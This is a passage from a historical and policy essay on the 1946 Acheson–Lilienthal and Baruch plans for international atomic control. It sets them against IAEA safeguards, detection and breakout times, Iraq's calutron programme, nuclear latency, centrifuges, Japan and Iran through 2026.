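An inspector who finds a uranium mine learns little if the treaty lets nations mine uranium and forbids only its use in bombs, because countries that obey the treaty would have mines too. The board's plan would forbid nations to mine uranium at all, so the mine itself would be a violation. The board expected a forbidden operation to be much easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful one.

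A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 countries are secretly working on a bomb and the other 980 are honest. Suppose also that the 20 cheats hide their mines more carefully when all national mines are illegal.

| | National mines lawful | National mines illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats with a visible mine | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
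| Honest countries with a visible mine | 490 of 980 (50%) | about 1 of 980 (0.1%) |
| Chance that a country with a visible mine is cheating | 18 in 508, or 3.5% | about 10 in 11, or 91% |

Seeing a mine barely changes the original 2 per cent if mines are lawful, but it is strong evidence if they are illegal, even though surveyors now miss half the cheats.

The result depends mainly on honest countries obeying the rule. If 1 per cent of them had an illegal mine, through carelessness or a quarrel over money, a visible mine would mean only about a 50 per cent chance of cheating. Poor surveying weakens the signal less. If surveyors found just one cheat in ten, a visible mine would still mean a 67 per cent chance of cheating. But poor surveying makes it less reassuring when no mine is found. With the figures in the table, a country where surveyors have found no illegal mine still has about a 1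 per cent chance of cheating, half the chance before they looked.

### How much time the board expected

The board gave several estimates of how long a country would need after a breach.

| Breach | Time | What the country would have by then |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a programme from nothing, with the theory known | "Many years" | Its first atomic weapons |
| Diverting the fuel of one licensed power reactor | Two or three years | A small number of weapons |
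| Seizing the authority's plants | A year or more | Enough weapons to influence a war |

The estimate of "many years" was too optimistic. The Manhattan Project took about three years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima despite starting with a severe shortage of ore. The estimates also imply that a secret mine would give the longest warning but be fairly easy to miss, while the seizure of an international plant would be obvious but give the shortest warning.

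The estimate for seizure assumes that the authority has achieved the strategic balance and kept its stocks of dangerous material small. The Department of State text lists both conditions just before the estimate. The estimate also refers to an arsenal, not a first bomb. At eight kilograms per bomb, a seized reactor that made 20 kilograms of plutonium a month would produce enough for one bomb in 12 days and 30 in a year. Even if the government needed several months to extract the first plutonium and build a weapon, it could have a bomb well before the end of the year. If it also seized a store of 80 kilograms of undenatured plutonium, it would have enough for ten bombs on the first day.

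The estimate for a diverted reactor depends above all on the authority controlling every enrichment plant. The twelve Manhattan Project scientists said in April 1946 that the delay would fall to some months if separation plants were ready. But the authority's own plants would stand on national soil, because the strategic balance required it. If a government seized the enrichment plant in its territory on the day it diverted its reactor fuel, it would have both the diluted uranium and the means to enrich it. The board estimated the time for diversion and for seizure separately and did not consider a government that did both.

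A government could also prepare before it visibly broke any rule. Its engineers could design the weapon, make the parts that contain no fissile material, and practise on harmless metal. Research on atomic explosives would be illegal for them, but it is much easier to hide than a mine or a reactor.

### Detection times at the IAEA

The IAEA must decide how often to inspect a plant, so it needs to estimate how quickly a government could use stolen material. Its safeguards glossary defines "conversion time" as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The definition assumes that the government already has all the necessary facilities, has tested the processes, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. It excludes the time needed to move the material to the factory and assemble the bomb.

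| Starting material | Amount treated as roughly enough for one bomb | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | The same | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | The same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

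The board allowed two or three years for denatured reactor fuel, while the IAEA allows three to twelve months for diluted uranium. Most of the difference arises because the board assumed a government would still have to build its plants, and the IAEA assumes it has already built them in secret. The shorter figure is more prudent where inspectors cannot rule out hidden plants.

Under these assumptions, inspectors should detect a theft in about the time it would take to convert the material into metal weapon parts, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA may accept a longer interval in a country where it has concluded that there are no undeclared materials or activities. Its traditional goal for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium was detection within one month. By the agency's own figures,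 a well-prepared government could finish the metal parts in less than a month, so detection that met this goal might still come too late.

Like the board, the IAEA maps the routes by which a country could acquire material for a bomb without judging whether the country intends to use them. But the law it applies is closer to the kind of treaty the board rejected. A country without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium or reprocess fuel as long as it declares the plant and accepts inspection. An undeclared plant is therefore a breach whatever its purpose, which preserves part of the board's danger signal, but a declared plant gives no such signal until its owner misuses it or material goes missing. By then the country may be close to a bomb, which is why diplomats later argued so much over "breakout time" in Iran.

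### Whether others would notice

In the report's chapter on scientific knowledge, the board conceded that a country might conceal even a vast effort. But later in the report, it wrote that once the authority was in place, a secret programme large enough to be a threat "should be impossible to hide", because such a programme needs many separate and difficult undertakings, and discovering any one of them would expose it.

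If a programme has five parts and the government has an even chance of hiding each, its chance of hiding all five is about 3 per cent, provided the five chances are independent. They probably are not, since a police state that can hide a reactor can probably hide a laboratory too. The calculation also gives equal weight to discovery at the mine and at the weapons factory, although the factory might be only weeks from finishing a bomb. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people without the American public learning what they were making, though Soviet spies found out.

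Inspectors later missed a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq, which ran before the Gulf War of 1991 while the IAEA was inspecting the country's declared material. According to the IAEA, the discovery of undeclared activities in several countries in the 1990s led it to look at each country's nuclear work as a whole, instead of concentrating on declared sites. The failure in Iraq counts less against the board's plan than against the IAEA's earlier inspections, because the authority's surveyors would have had a right to travel. But the surveyors would have been looking for ore, and Iraq got some of its uranium from a fertiliser plant and enriched uranium in factories. The authority would have needed evidence and a court's support before it could ask to enter these sites.

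Slow theft from the authority's own plants would involve no visible act. Someone who wanted eight kilograms of plutonium in a year would have to take about 150 grams a week, which could be less than the measurement error in a large plant. The IAEA calls this "protracted diversion" and looks for it in the plant's material accounts. The authority would have had to do the same, and some of its employees would have been citizens of the country that wanted the plutonium.

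### Whether a breach would prove warlike intent

An unlicensed mine would be illegal under the board's plan, but that does not make it an "unambiguous danger signal of warlike purposes", as the board concluded. In 1938 Mexico seized the property of foreign oil companies for economic and political reasons, and a government that seized one of the authority's reactors might likewise want control of the electricity. Minor breaches would be even more ambiguous. The plan made any national stockpile of thorium illegal, but monazite, which companies mine for rare earths, contains thorium, so an ordinary company could break the rule by keeping its waste.

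The board also wanted early warning, and early acts are often the hardest to interpret. It counted an unlicensed plutonium reactor as a danger signal, along with "any move in that direction". The first moves might be buying very pure graphite or hiring physicists, which a country might do for other reasons. If the authority waited until the reactor building was up, it could be more certain but would have less time to respond.

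Exceptions for particular purposes would weaken the signal further. One of the four historical cases in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. American satellites found this one far inland in 1983. Its location should have been enough to establish a breach, but the treaty made an exception for radars that track objects in space, and the Soviet government claimed that this was one of them. It did not admit the breach until 1989. The board's plan would have avoided some disputes of this kind, because a government could not have excused an unlicensed reactor by claiming that it was for power.

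### After detection

Even perfect detection will not deter a government that expects to escape the consequences of a breach. Fred Iklé made this objection in *After Detection* (1961) to the arms-control proposals of his day, which he thought paid too much attention to finding violations. In that article, he wrote that a government considering a breach will ask whether it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction (quoted in Roberts, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, 2001). He had already developed the same argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force.

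Iklé distrusted world opinion because people forget quickly. He also expected the injured country to hesitate, since responding to a violation that had already succeeded might endanger its other policies. He thought economic and political sanctions could help, more against cautious governments than reckless ones, but would probably fail without military measures. He divided military measures into those that only restore the situation before the treaty and those that leave the violator worse off.

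The distinction can be put in simple terms. Let *g* be what a government gains if it gets away with cheating, *c* the cost to it of punishment, and *p* the chance that others both detect the breach and punish it. On average, cheating is a losing bet only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *g*.

If other countries only restore the old balance, *c* is zero and a country never ends up worse off for cheating, however good the detection. If they detect and punish nine cheats in ten, the loss from punishment has to be only a little more than a ninth of the gain from cheating. But weak resolve can undo most of the benefit of good detection. If they detect nine in ten and punish only half of those, *p* falls to 0.45 and the loss has to be more than about 1.2 times the gain.

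The board's main answer to a seizure was that the other host countries would seize the plants on their own territory. Iklé called this kind of response restorative. The violator would lose its fuel deliveries and some goodwill, but it would not be much worse off if it had wanted an arms race anyway. Baruch saw this weakness, so he insisted on punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

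The board wanted danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid" because of their effect on public opinion (Department of State). Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles suggest that vividness may not be enough. In March 1935 Hitler publicly announced he was introducing conscription, which the treaty forbade. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent the size of its own, far beyond what the treaty allowed.

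North Korea is the best test of Iklé's objection in the nuclear field. The IAEA found inconsistencies in the country's account of its plutonium and reported them to the Security Council in 1993, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments therefore had about 13 years' warning, far more than the board expected after a seizure. They used some of that time, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. Roberts writes that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, thought sanctions had helped bring the North Koreans to agree.

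Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty worked in this case because inspectors exposed the violation and gave other governments credible grounds to act. They point out that neither the treaty nor the IAEA can enforce compliance. Their defence of the inspectors is fair, but they in effect concede Iklé's main point. The board had promised security, and the warning did not provide it, because North Korea still built a bomb.

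An international staff expelled from its own plant would have been a much more credible witness to a violation than the United States later was. Roberts describes how American allies came to distrust American evidence of violations, partly because Washington had failed to prove its claims about chemical and biological weapons in the 1980s. But Roberts also found that countries took little interest in distant violations. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq. A country with no reactor and no dangerous neighbour might likewise have done little about a seizure.

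Governments also consider who the violator is. Kaplow (2015) argues that they judge a violator's aims from the treaties it has joined, and use this to estimate whether punishment would work and how much the violation will harm them. If he is right, motive would still have affected how governments responded to a breach, even though the board had removed it from the definition of one. Washington would probably have treated an unlicensed Canadian reactor very differently from a Soviet one, although both would have been the same breach.

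Governments also have limited time to respond. A country that moves quickly enough could finish a bomb before others stop it, as The National Interest's *Nuclear Power Must Not Lead to Nuclear Bombs* warns, and they would then have far fewer ways to make it give the bomb up. Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, considered enforcement the main weakness of the present system because it depends on agreement in the Security Council. Baruch's proposal would have removed the veto, but the other members would still have had to decide whether to confront a great power that might have an arsenal within a year or so.

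## Why the authority was to do its own research

The board thought that an agency that only inspected would gradually lose the ability to recognise danger signals, so it wanted the authority to run its own laboratories and lead the world in atomic science. It also wanted the authority to study atomic explosives, even though the authority was meant to prevent atomic war.

### The board's argument

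Barnard and colleagues objected that inspectors can't look for a factory whose principle is new to them. A government that discovers such a principle has good reason to hide it, so the authority could not count on learning about it from published research. They therefore concluded that the authority must be "at least as inventive" as anyone who might try to evade it.

Surveyors could find an enrichment plant like those at Oak Ridge by its size and its heavy use of electricity, but a compact, efficient process would make both clues useless. If the authority's own engineers were trying to make enrichment cheaper, they would have a fair chance of discovering that process first, or at least of learning what equipment it needed. They could not be sure of this, because the plan left nations free to do research on everything except explosives, and a government could keep its own laboratory's discovery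 secret. The board hoped that constant contact between the authority's scientists and everyone else's would make such secrecy less likely.

The board's second reason was staffing. It had already compared inspectors unfavourably with airline employees. In *Atomic Explosives*, a talk published that May, Oppenheimer (1946) doubted that inspectors would have the motivation or endurance to enforce even a total ban on uranium mining, about the simplest rule to check, because the work would be so dreary. He thought the authority could flourish only if it had something valuable to do, so he believed the peaceful uses of atomic energy would help make control possible, although most people saw them as the main obstacle to it.

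The authority also needed to be the best-informed agency in order to redraw the line between safe and dangerous activities. Baruch adopted this argument almost word for word, and *The Baruch Plan* added that leadership in knowledge would itself give the authority power, in addition to its legal rights.

### A laboratory for atomic explosives

To know more than anyone else about what could be made into a bomb, the authority would have to study bombs. The board wrote that the art of atomic weapons was in its infancy, and that ignorance of such catastrophic weapons was itself a danger. It also thought a complete ban on studying them would be hard to enforce. But it didn't want nations competing in this work, so it proposed that only the authority do it. Baruch's plan gave the authority the "sole and exclusive right" to this research. *Atomic Energy Control*, in the February 1948 Dartmouth Alumni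 Magazine, likewise explained that the authority would study weapons in order to supervise better.

In 1946 Oppenheimer distinguished studying atomic weapons from producing them, a distinction the board's report had left vague. Some people had proposed that an international agency should hold a stock of bombs. He thought this a mistake, because a bomb kills the innocent along with the guilty and so is no use for police work, and because the government of any country that hosted the stock would be tempted to seize it.

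In testimony to the UN commission on 29 April 1947, Oppenheimer drew a second distinction, between finding out what kinds of atomic explosion are possible and improving the weapons (Oppenheimer 1947, *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*). Nobody would work on better fuses or delivery systems without warlike intent, but even a peaceful world might need to know which materials could explode. He thought one or two laboratories would be enough, and that they might go a decade without any ideas worth pursuing.

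One task for the authority's researchers, in Oppenheimer's example, would be to try ways of making denatured material explode. A year after the board had based a whole class of safe reactors on denaturing, Oppenheimer told the commission that neither he nor, as far as he knew, any American colleague could say how useful it would be. Such research might also blur the distinction between study and production, because to prove that a denatured material would explode, the authority might occasionally have to build a bomb and set it off.

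Explosives would have been a small part of the authority's research. Oppenheimer expected the whole programme to need perhaps 10 per cent of the world's physicists and chemists and 5 per cent of its chemical and mining engineers. He proposed about half a dozen large laboratories and sorted the work by how much control the authority needed over it.

| Work | The authority's role | What nations could do |
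|---|---|---|
| Atomic explosives | Monopoly | Nothing that required a significant amount of nuclear fuel |
| Reactor development with large amounts of explosive or potentially explosive material | Monopoly | None of their own |
| Radioactive fission products as poisons | Possibly a monopoly | To be decided |
| Raw materials, methods of detection, control and safety | Must do the work in its own laboratories | Take part freely |
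| Small research reactors | Make them available | Use them, and perhaps run them under licence |
| Fundamental physics | Support it, perhaps with a large particle accelerator | Carry on as before |

Oppenheimer disagreed with both the board, which had classed all research on atomic explosives as dangerous, and the official American working paper. He thought it pointless to forbid people to think about bombs, and doubted that anyone could stop general staffs from "brooding about targets". The authority could enforce a ban on experiments with nuclear fuel because it would know where the fuel was. Such a ban would have been much more practical than policing ideas, but it would have allowed a government to complete a bomb design on paper without breaking any rule.

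The staged transfer also created a difficulty, because the authority would learn how to build a bomb only at the last stage but was to start licensing reactors on denatured fuel much sooner. It might therefore have had to judge whether denatured fuel was safe before it knew much about bombs. Until it learned more, it would have had to take the word of the United States, and the research mandate was supposed to prevent that kind of dependence.

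### Three objections

An international weapons laboratory would teach people from many countries how to build bombs. The board accepted that knowledge would spread, and argued that international control was impossible in the long run unless all countries shared the same knowledge. Oppenheimer told the commission that under international control, knowledge of explosives would be more dangerous if kept secret than if widely known. He also warned that the subject was so complex that it was "very hard to give away a secret" and teaching it would take weeks of work.

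Whether this answer is good enough depends on how a country gets its fissile material. If it starts with a secret mine, it will need years to produce the material and can design the bomb in the meantime, so knowing the design in advance saves little time. But if it seizes an international plant with plutonium in store, designing and building the weapon may be the slowest step. A few engineers who had worked in the authority's explosives laboratory could then save it many months. The objection is therefore most serious for a seizure, where the board's plan already gave the least warning.

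Loyalty is a separate problem, because a physicist on an international staff who found a way to use denatured plutonium in a bomb might tell his own government before his colleagues. Wartime Los Alamos was partly international, with a team of British scientists on its staff. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied that design. Oppenheimer's policy of complete openness would have left little reason to spy on work the authority's laboratory had published, but it would not have helped if a physicist kept a discovery to himself.

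The laboratories would also have been hard to fit into the strategic balance, a problem the board did not discuss. The authority could spread a dozen reactors among the great powers, but with only one or two explosives laboratories, it could not place one in each. A host country that seized its laboratory would gain the equipment, the records and perhaps some of the staff.

The remaining objection, familiar from the US Atomic Energy Commission, is that people who develop a technology may judge its dangers leniently. The board replied that a combined staff would choose plants that were easy to check. That is a good reason to include inspectors when engineers design a reactor, but the engineers may still not be candid about the faults of a reactor they have spent ten years developing.

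Oppenheimer had noticed that a laboratory's purpose affects the people in it. He recalled that Enrico Fermi came to him somewhat horrified after arriving at Los Alamos, because the people there were "actually interested in developing atomic weapons". He told the story to explain why the authority should keep pure science and planned development apart, since a laboratory that mixes them soon becomes all one or all the other. The point seems just as relevant to mixing development with inspection, though Oppenheimer did not apply it there.

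### Iraq's calutrons

Governments later created an agency close to the one the board had warned against. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, promotes atomic energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. It is allowed to do research and run laboratories, but it has no mandate to study explosives and has never led the world in nuclear technology. If the board was right, the IAEA's inspectors should at some point have missed something because they did not understand it.

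They did miss an old method in Iraq, electromagnetic separation, which Iraq decided on in the early 1980s after Israel had bombed its reactor near Baghdad. A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 curves a little more sharply than uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. Calutrons had done the last stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, and some were still running at Oak Ridge when the board visited in 1946. The United States then largely stopped using them to make bomb material, because gaseous diffusion was much cheaper, and published a good deal about how they worked.

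Most experts assumed that no country would go back to such an inefficient process, but it had advantages for Iraq. Iraqi engineers could build much of the equipment at home and order other parts abroad without arousing suspicion, because exporting countries were watching for centrifuge parts instead. Some of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where IAEA inspectors regularly came to check reactor fuel. The inspectors went to the buildings that held declared material and had no routine right to enter the others.

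After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq. Inspectors who visited a bombed site at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, in May 1991 could not tell what it had been for. John Googin, a chemist who had worked at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, recognised parts in photographs as belonging to calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. In June, inspectors used American intelligence to pursue trucks carrying the equipment away, and photographed them while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme on 7 July. It had enriched about a kilogram of uranium this way, to well below weapon grade, but it was installing many more machines.

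This episode supports the board's argument less than it first appears to. The board had worried about methods that inspectors had never heard of, but any nuclear engineer could have read about calutrons in a library. The IAEA missed them mainly because it had no right to inspect the sites where Iraq was working on them. A laboratory at the forefront of enrichment research might even have paid less attention to a process that everyone considered obsolete. Knowledge did matter once inspectors got in, but the knowledge that helped was the memory of a man from an old plant, and the IAEA could get it by asking him.

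### What the IAEA changed and how it gets expertise

In 1992 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed that inspectors could ask for access to undeclared sites. The Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement, requires countries that sign it to report much more, including enrichment research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of electromagnetic separators. With help from member states, the agency also compiled a technical guide to every known route from ore to weapon-usable material, including obsolete ones, and the signs each would leave.

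Oppenheimer suggested in 1947 that the authority should investigate whether secret plants could be detected by their radioactivity. Inspectors later began to wipe surfaces in and around nuclear plants with small cloths. Laboratories can identify the isotopes in uranium particles on the cloths, even particles far too small to see, and so find out whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the level its owner declared. This method came largely from American weapons and intelligence laboratories, which had developed it for their own purposes. In 2003 inspectors used it to find particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran that did not fit the country's declarations.

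The IAEA now has two safeguards laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, one for nuclear material and one for these swipe samples. It also sends samples to a network of about two dozen laboratories in member states, so that no single government controls the result. More than 20 countries run support programmes, which develop instruments, lend experts and pay for training. The United States set up the first in 1977. New inspectors learn to measure nuclear material at Los Alamos, which the board had expected the United States to give up eventually.

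The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards was roughly €160 million in 2024, plus voluntary contributions. Los Alamos alone spends about $5 billion a year. The IAEA could not lead the world in nuclear research on its budget, and it does not try to. The board's prediction that inspection would fail to attract able people has proved too pessimistic, although experts on loan and outside laboratories do some of the most specialised work.

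### Research of its own, or access to other people's

Access has mattered more than original research for finding secret plants. The IAEA's main improvements after 1991 were wider legal rights, intelligence from governments and techniques that other laboratories had invented. But it needed enough skill of its own to judge what it received, or it would have had no basis for disagreeing with its members. In 2002 the American government claimed that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for centrifuges. IAEA specialists examined the evidence, consulted outside experts and correctly reported in March 2003 that the tubes were probably for rockets, as Iraq had said.

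The board has a better case when the job is deciding what counts as dangerous. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers could make a bomb with about one kilogram of plutonium and that the IAEA should lower its eight-kilogram figure, but the IAEA kept it. The agency can consult weapon designers from countries that have the bomb, but it cannot do the experiments itself or publish what those countries keep secret. The argument over the 1962 test of reactor-grade plutonium has lasted so long for the same reason. An international laboratory could have tested such claims and published enough of its results to settle them.

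The IAEA can borrow expertise on weapons only because several countries still make them. When its staff found Iraqi documents on bomb design in 1991, and again when Libya handed over a design in 2004, specialists from states with nuclear weapons examined them. Under the board's plan, no nation would have had a weapons laboratory, and the people who had built the first bombs would eventually have retired. The authority could then either have preserved the knowledge itself or done without it. The IAEA's experience shows that an inspectorate can do without weapons research while nations still have arsenals, but it is little evidence of whether the authority could have done without it after those arsenals were gone.

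## Nuclear latency and the erosion of the 1946 boundary

The board wanted to take four dangerous classes of activity away from nations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons only one of them, work on the weapon itself, and allows the other three as long as the IAEA can check them. A government can therefore come very close to having a bomb without breaking any of its commitments.

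### Latency, hedging and breakout time

A country has nuclear latency if it has the means to build a bomb quickly but has not built one. Researchers counting latent countries usually look for plants, because they can observe them. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a 2021 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, defines latency as the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, and counts 31 countries that have had it at some time. This definition puts a country with one small pilot plant in the same group as a country with a whole industry. *Nuclear Weapons Latency* instead treats latency as a length of time, a country's "latent period", which new plants and decisions can shorten.

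Hedging is latency that a government maintains deliberately, to keep the option of building a bomb. A country can also become latent simply by going into the nuclear fuel business, as the Netherlands did. Inspectors can measure a plant's capacity, but they have to infer hedging from documents or from plants that make no commercial sense.

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-usable material for one bomb, starting from the plants and stocks it already has. It doesn't include the time needed to design and build the weapon, so a country with a breakout time of a week might still need many months to make a bomb.

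### How the dangerous activities became lawful

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. Governments created the IAEA, but they mostly traded with each other directly. The United States exported research reactors and trained foreign engineers, and at a conference in Geneva in 1955 several countries published much of the chemistry of reprocessing. The buyers promised to use what they received peacefully, the kind of promise the board had refused to rely on.

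India made such a promise when Canada supplied it with a research reactor, which started up in 1960 using heavy water from the United States. India built its own reprocessing plant, extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and in May 1974 exploded a device that it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. Canada disagreed that their agreement allowed this and ended its nuclear cooperation, but by then India had the plutonium and the skills. The board would have counted the reactor as a dangerous activity, so the dispute would have come 14 years earlier and would not have depended on India's purpose.

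India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For countries that did, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they obey the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Critics of national fuel plants argue that activities so close to a bomb cannot count as peaceful use. They add that the negotiators rejected Spanish and Mexican proposals to make suppliers share the whole technology of reactors and fuels. But a country may own a plant even if nobody has a duty to sell it one. William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment under safeguards would not violate the treaty.

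Foster's reading fits the text and how governments have behaved since. It establishes that the treaty permits enrichment, but not that states have a right to enrich that nobody may limit. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching, and Article IV did not prevent that order.

### Wohlstetter's argument

Albert Wohlstetter, whose team found the wartime memoranda on plutonium, described the result in a 1976 magazine article, "Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules". The treaty forbids a country to make a bomb but lets it accumulate separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium under inspection. Meanwhile, the country can design the non-nuclear parts of a weapon in private. The remaining steps may then take days, while other governments need weeks or months to learn of a diversion, agree on what it means and respond. Inspectors could therefore do their job perfectly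 and still give no useful warning. Wohlstetter wanted suppliers to stop spreading material and plants that left so little time, and he thought power stations could do without them. Nuclear Policy 101 cites a chapter from his team's 1979 book as a later treatment of the board's problem of how to separate safe activities from dangerous ones.

Defenders of civil reprocessing replied that countries which wanted bombs had built special plants for the purpose, because power stations were a slow and conspicuous way to get plutonium. Some also claimed that plutonium from power stations would not work in a bomb, but American weapons designers had rejected that claim. Other critics thought that refusing to supply plants would backfire, since a country that could not buy one under safeguards might build one without them. Governments with neither bombs nor fuel plants resented a rule that would leave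 both to the countries that already had them.

The historical reply is right about most weapons programmes, but it concerns how likely countries are to cheat. Wohlstetter was writing about how much time other countries would have to respond if one did. The warning about backfiring is harder to dismiss, because India built its reprocessing plant itself and a supplier's embargo could not have undone that.

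### What the gas centrifuge changed

Wohlstetter was mainly worried about plutonium. For uranium, the huge size of enrichment plants still gave the board's line some protection in the 1970s. Nuclear Policy 101 explains that a diffusion plant would take at least a year to build and nearly another year to produce its first gram of weapon-grade uranium, and that nobody could realistically hide one. The board had warned that enrichment might not always require such large plants, and the gas centrifuge made smaller ones possible.

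A centrifuge is a thin cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the wall moves faster than sound. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, and a slow circulation along the cylinder carries the lighter gas to one end. One stage of a diffusion plant can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most about 0.4 per cent, so the wartime plant at Oak Ridge needed nearly 3,000 stages. A single centrifuge can raise that ratio by 20 per cent or more.

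Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Producing a bomb's worth of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units. The estimates in the right-hand column below assume about 1,100 fairly modern centrifuges, each doing five units a year and packed about as densely as Iran planned at its main plant.

| | Wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge | Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year |
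|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 490,000 square metres | About 1,500 square metres |
| Electricity per unit of work | About 2,400 kilowatt-hours (later diffusion plants) | About 100 kilowatt-hours |
| Power supply | Its own 238-megawatt power station | Under 100 kilowatts |
| What an outsider could see | A building half a mile long, with cooling towers | An ordinary workshop, or a tunnel entrance |

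The Oak Ridge plant could produce much more than one bomb's worth a year, so the floor areas exaggerate the difference. Electricity use per unit of work is a fairer comparison, and it still falls by a factor of more than 20.

The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges and dropped them. Captured German and Austrian engineers developed a much better machine in the Soviet Union after the war, and one of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt it in the United States in the late 1950s. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took European designs home to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

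The Acheson–Lilienthal Report reserved enrichment "by any methods now known to us" for the international authority, so an unlicensed centrifuge plant would still have been a breach. But the authority would have had much less chance of finding it, because its power engineers could not have noticed a plant that used less electricity than many supermarkets.

Centrifuges also weaken denaturing and the control of ore, since both depend on the authority finding any secret enrichment plant. They make a seized plant more dangerous too, because a centrifuge plant holds little gas and its new owners could start making more highly enriched uranium within days. Fueling one large power station takes about 120,000 separative work units a year, enough for some 20 bombs.

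### Japan

Japan has built nearly everything the board wanted to keep out of national hands. It reprocessed fuel at Tokai from 1977, after the Carter administration reluctantly agreed, and opened a centrifuge plant at Rokkasho in 1992. A much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, decades behind schedule, could separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. Japan also owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The eight to nine tonnes stored in Japan would be enough for about 1,000 bombs at the IAEA's planning figure.

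All this is lawful, and Japan has been among the IAEA's most cooperative members. It is harder to say whether Japan is also hedging. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons while not acquiring them for the time being. That is hedging by definition, but the government never declared it policy, and Japan, with little fuel of its own, had other reasons to want plutonium. The board's rule would have applied regardless of Japan's motives.

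### Iran

An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Iran replied that it had broken no rule by building there in secret, because its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran was probably right, which makes Natanz a very good example of Wohlstetter's argument. But inspectors also found that Iran had imported and processed uranium without declaring it, which breached the agreement under any interpretation.

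In July 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on a deal meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, using 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. Those centrifuges could do roughly 4,500 units of enrichment work a year, and producing the permitted stock would already have taken about 900, which together make the 5,400 units needed for one bomb.

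The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. By May 2025, up to 350 modern centrifuges in the underground plant at Fordow were helping to produce more than 34 kilograms a month of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA considers about 42 kilograms of this material theoretically enough for one bomb after further enrichment, as Fortune (2025) reported, so Fordow was producing enough for one roughly every five weeks. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 97 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. That month, American military intelligence estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week.

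Inspectors last verified Iran's stock of enriched uranium on 17 May 2025. The IAEA put the total at 9,247.6 kilograms, a small part of which was based on Iran's own estimates. About 409 kilograms was enriched to 60 per cent. The better-known figure of 440.9 kilograms is the IAEA's estimate of the 60 per cent stock on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants. It is based on information from Iran, the agency's last inspections and how the plants had been running. If enriched further, that amount would be enough for about ten bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

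The United States joined the attack, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran said it would suspend the agreement when UN sanctions returned later that month (Arms Control Today, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 votes in favour (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

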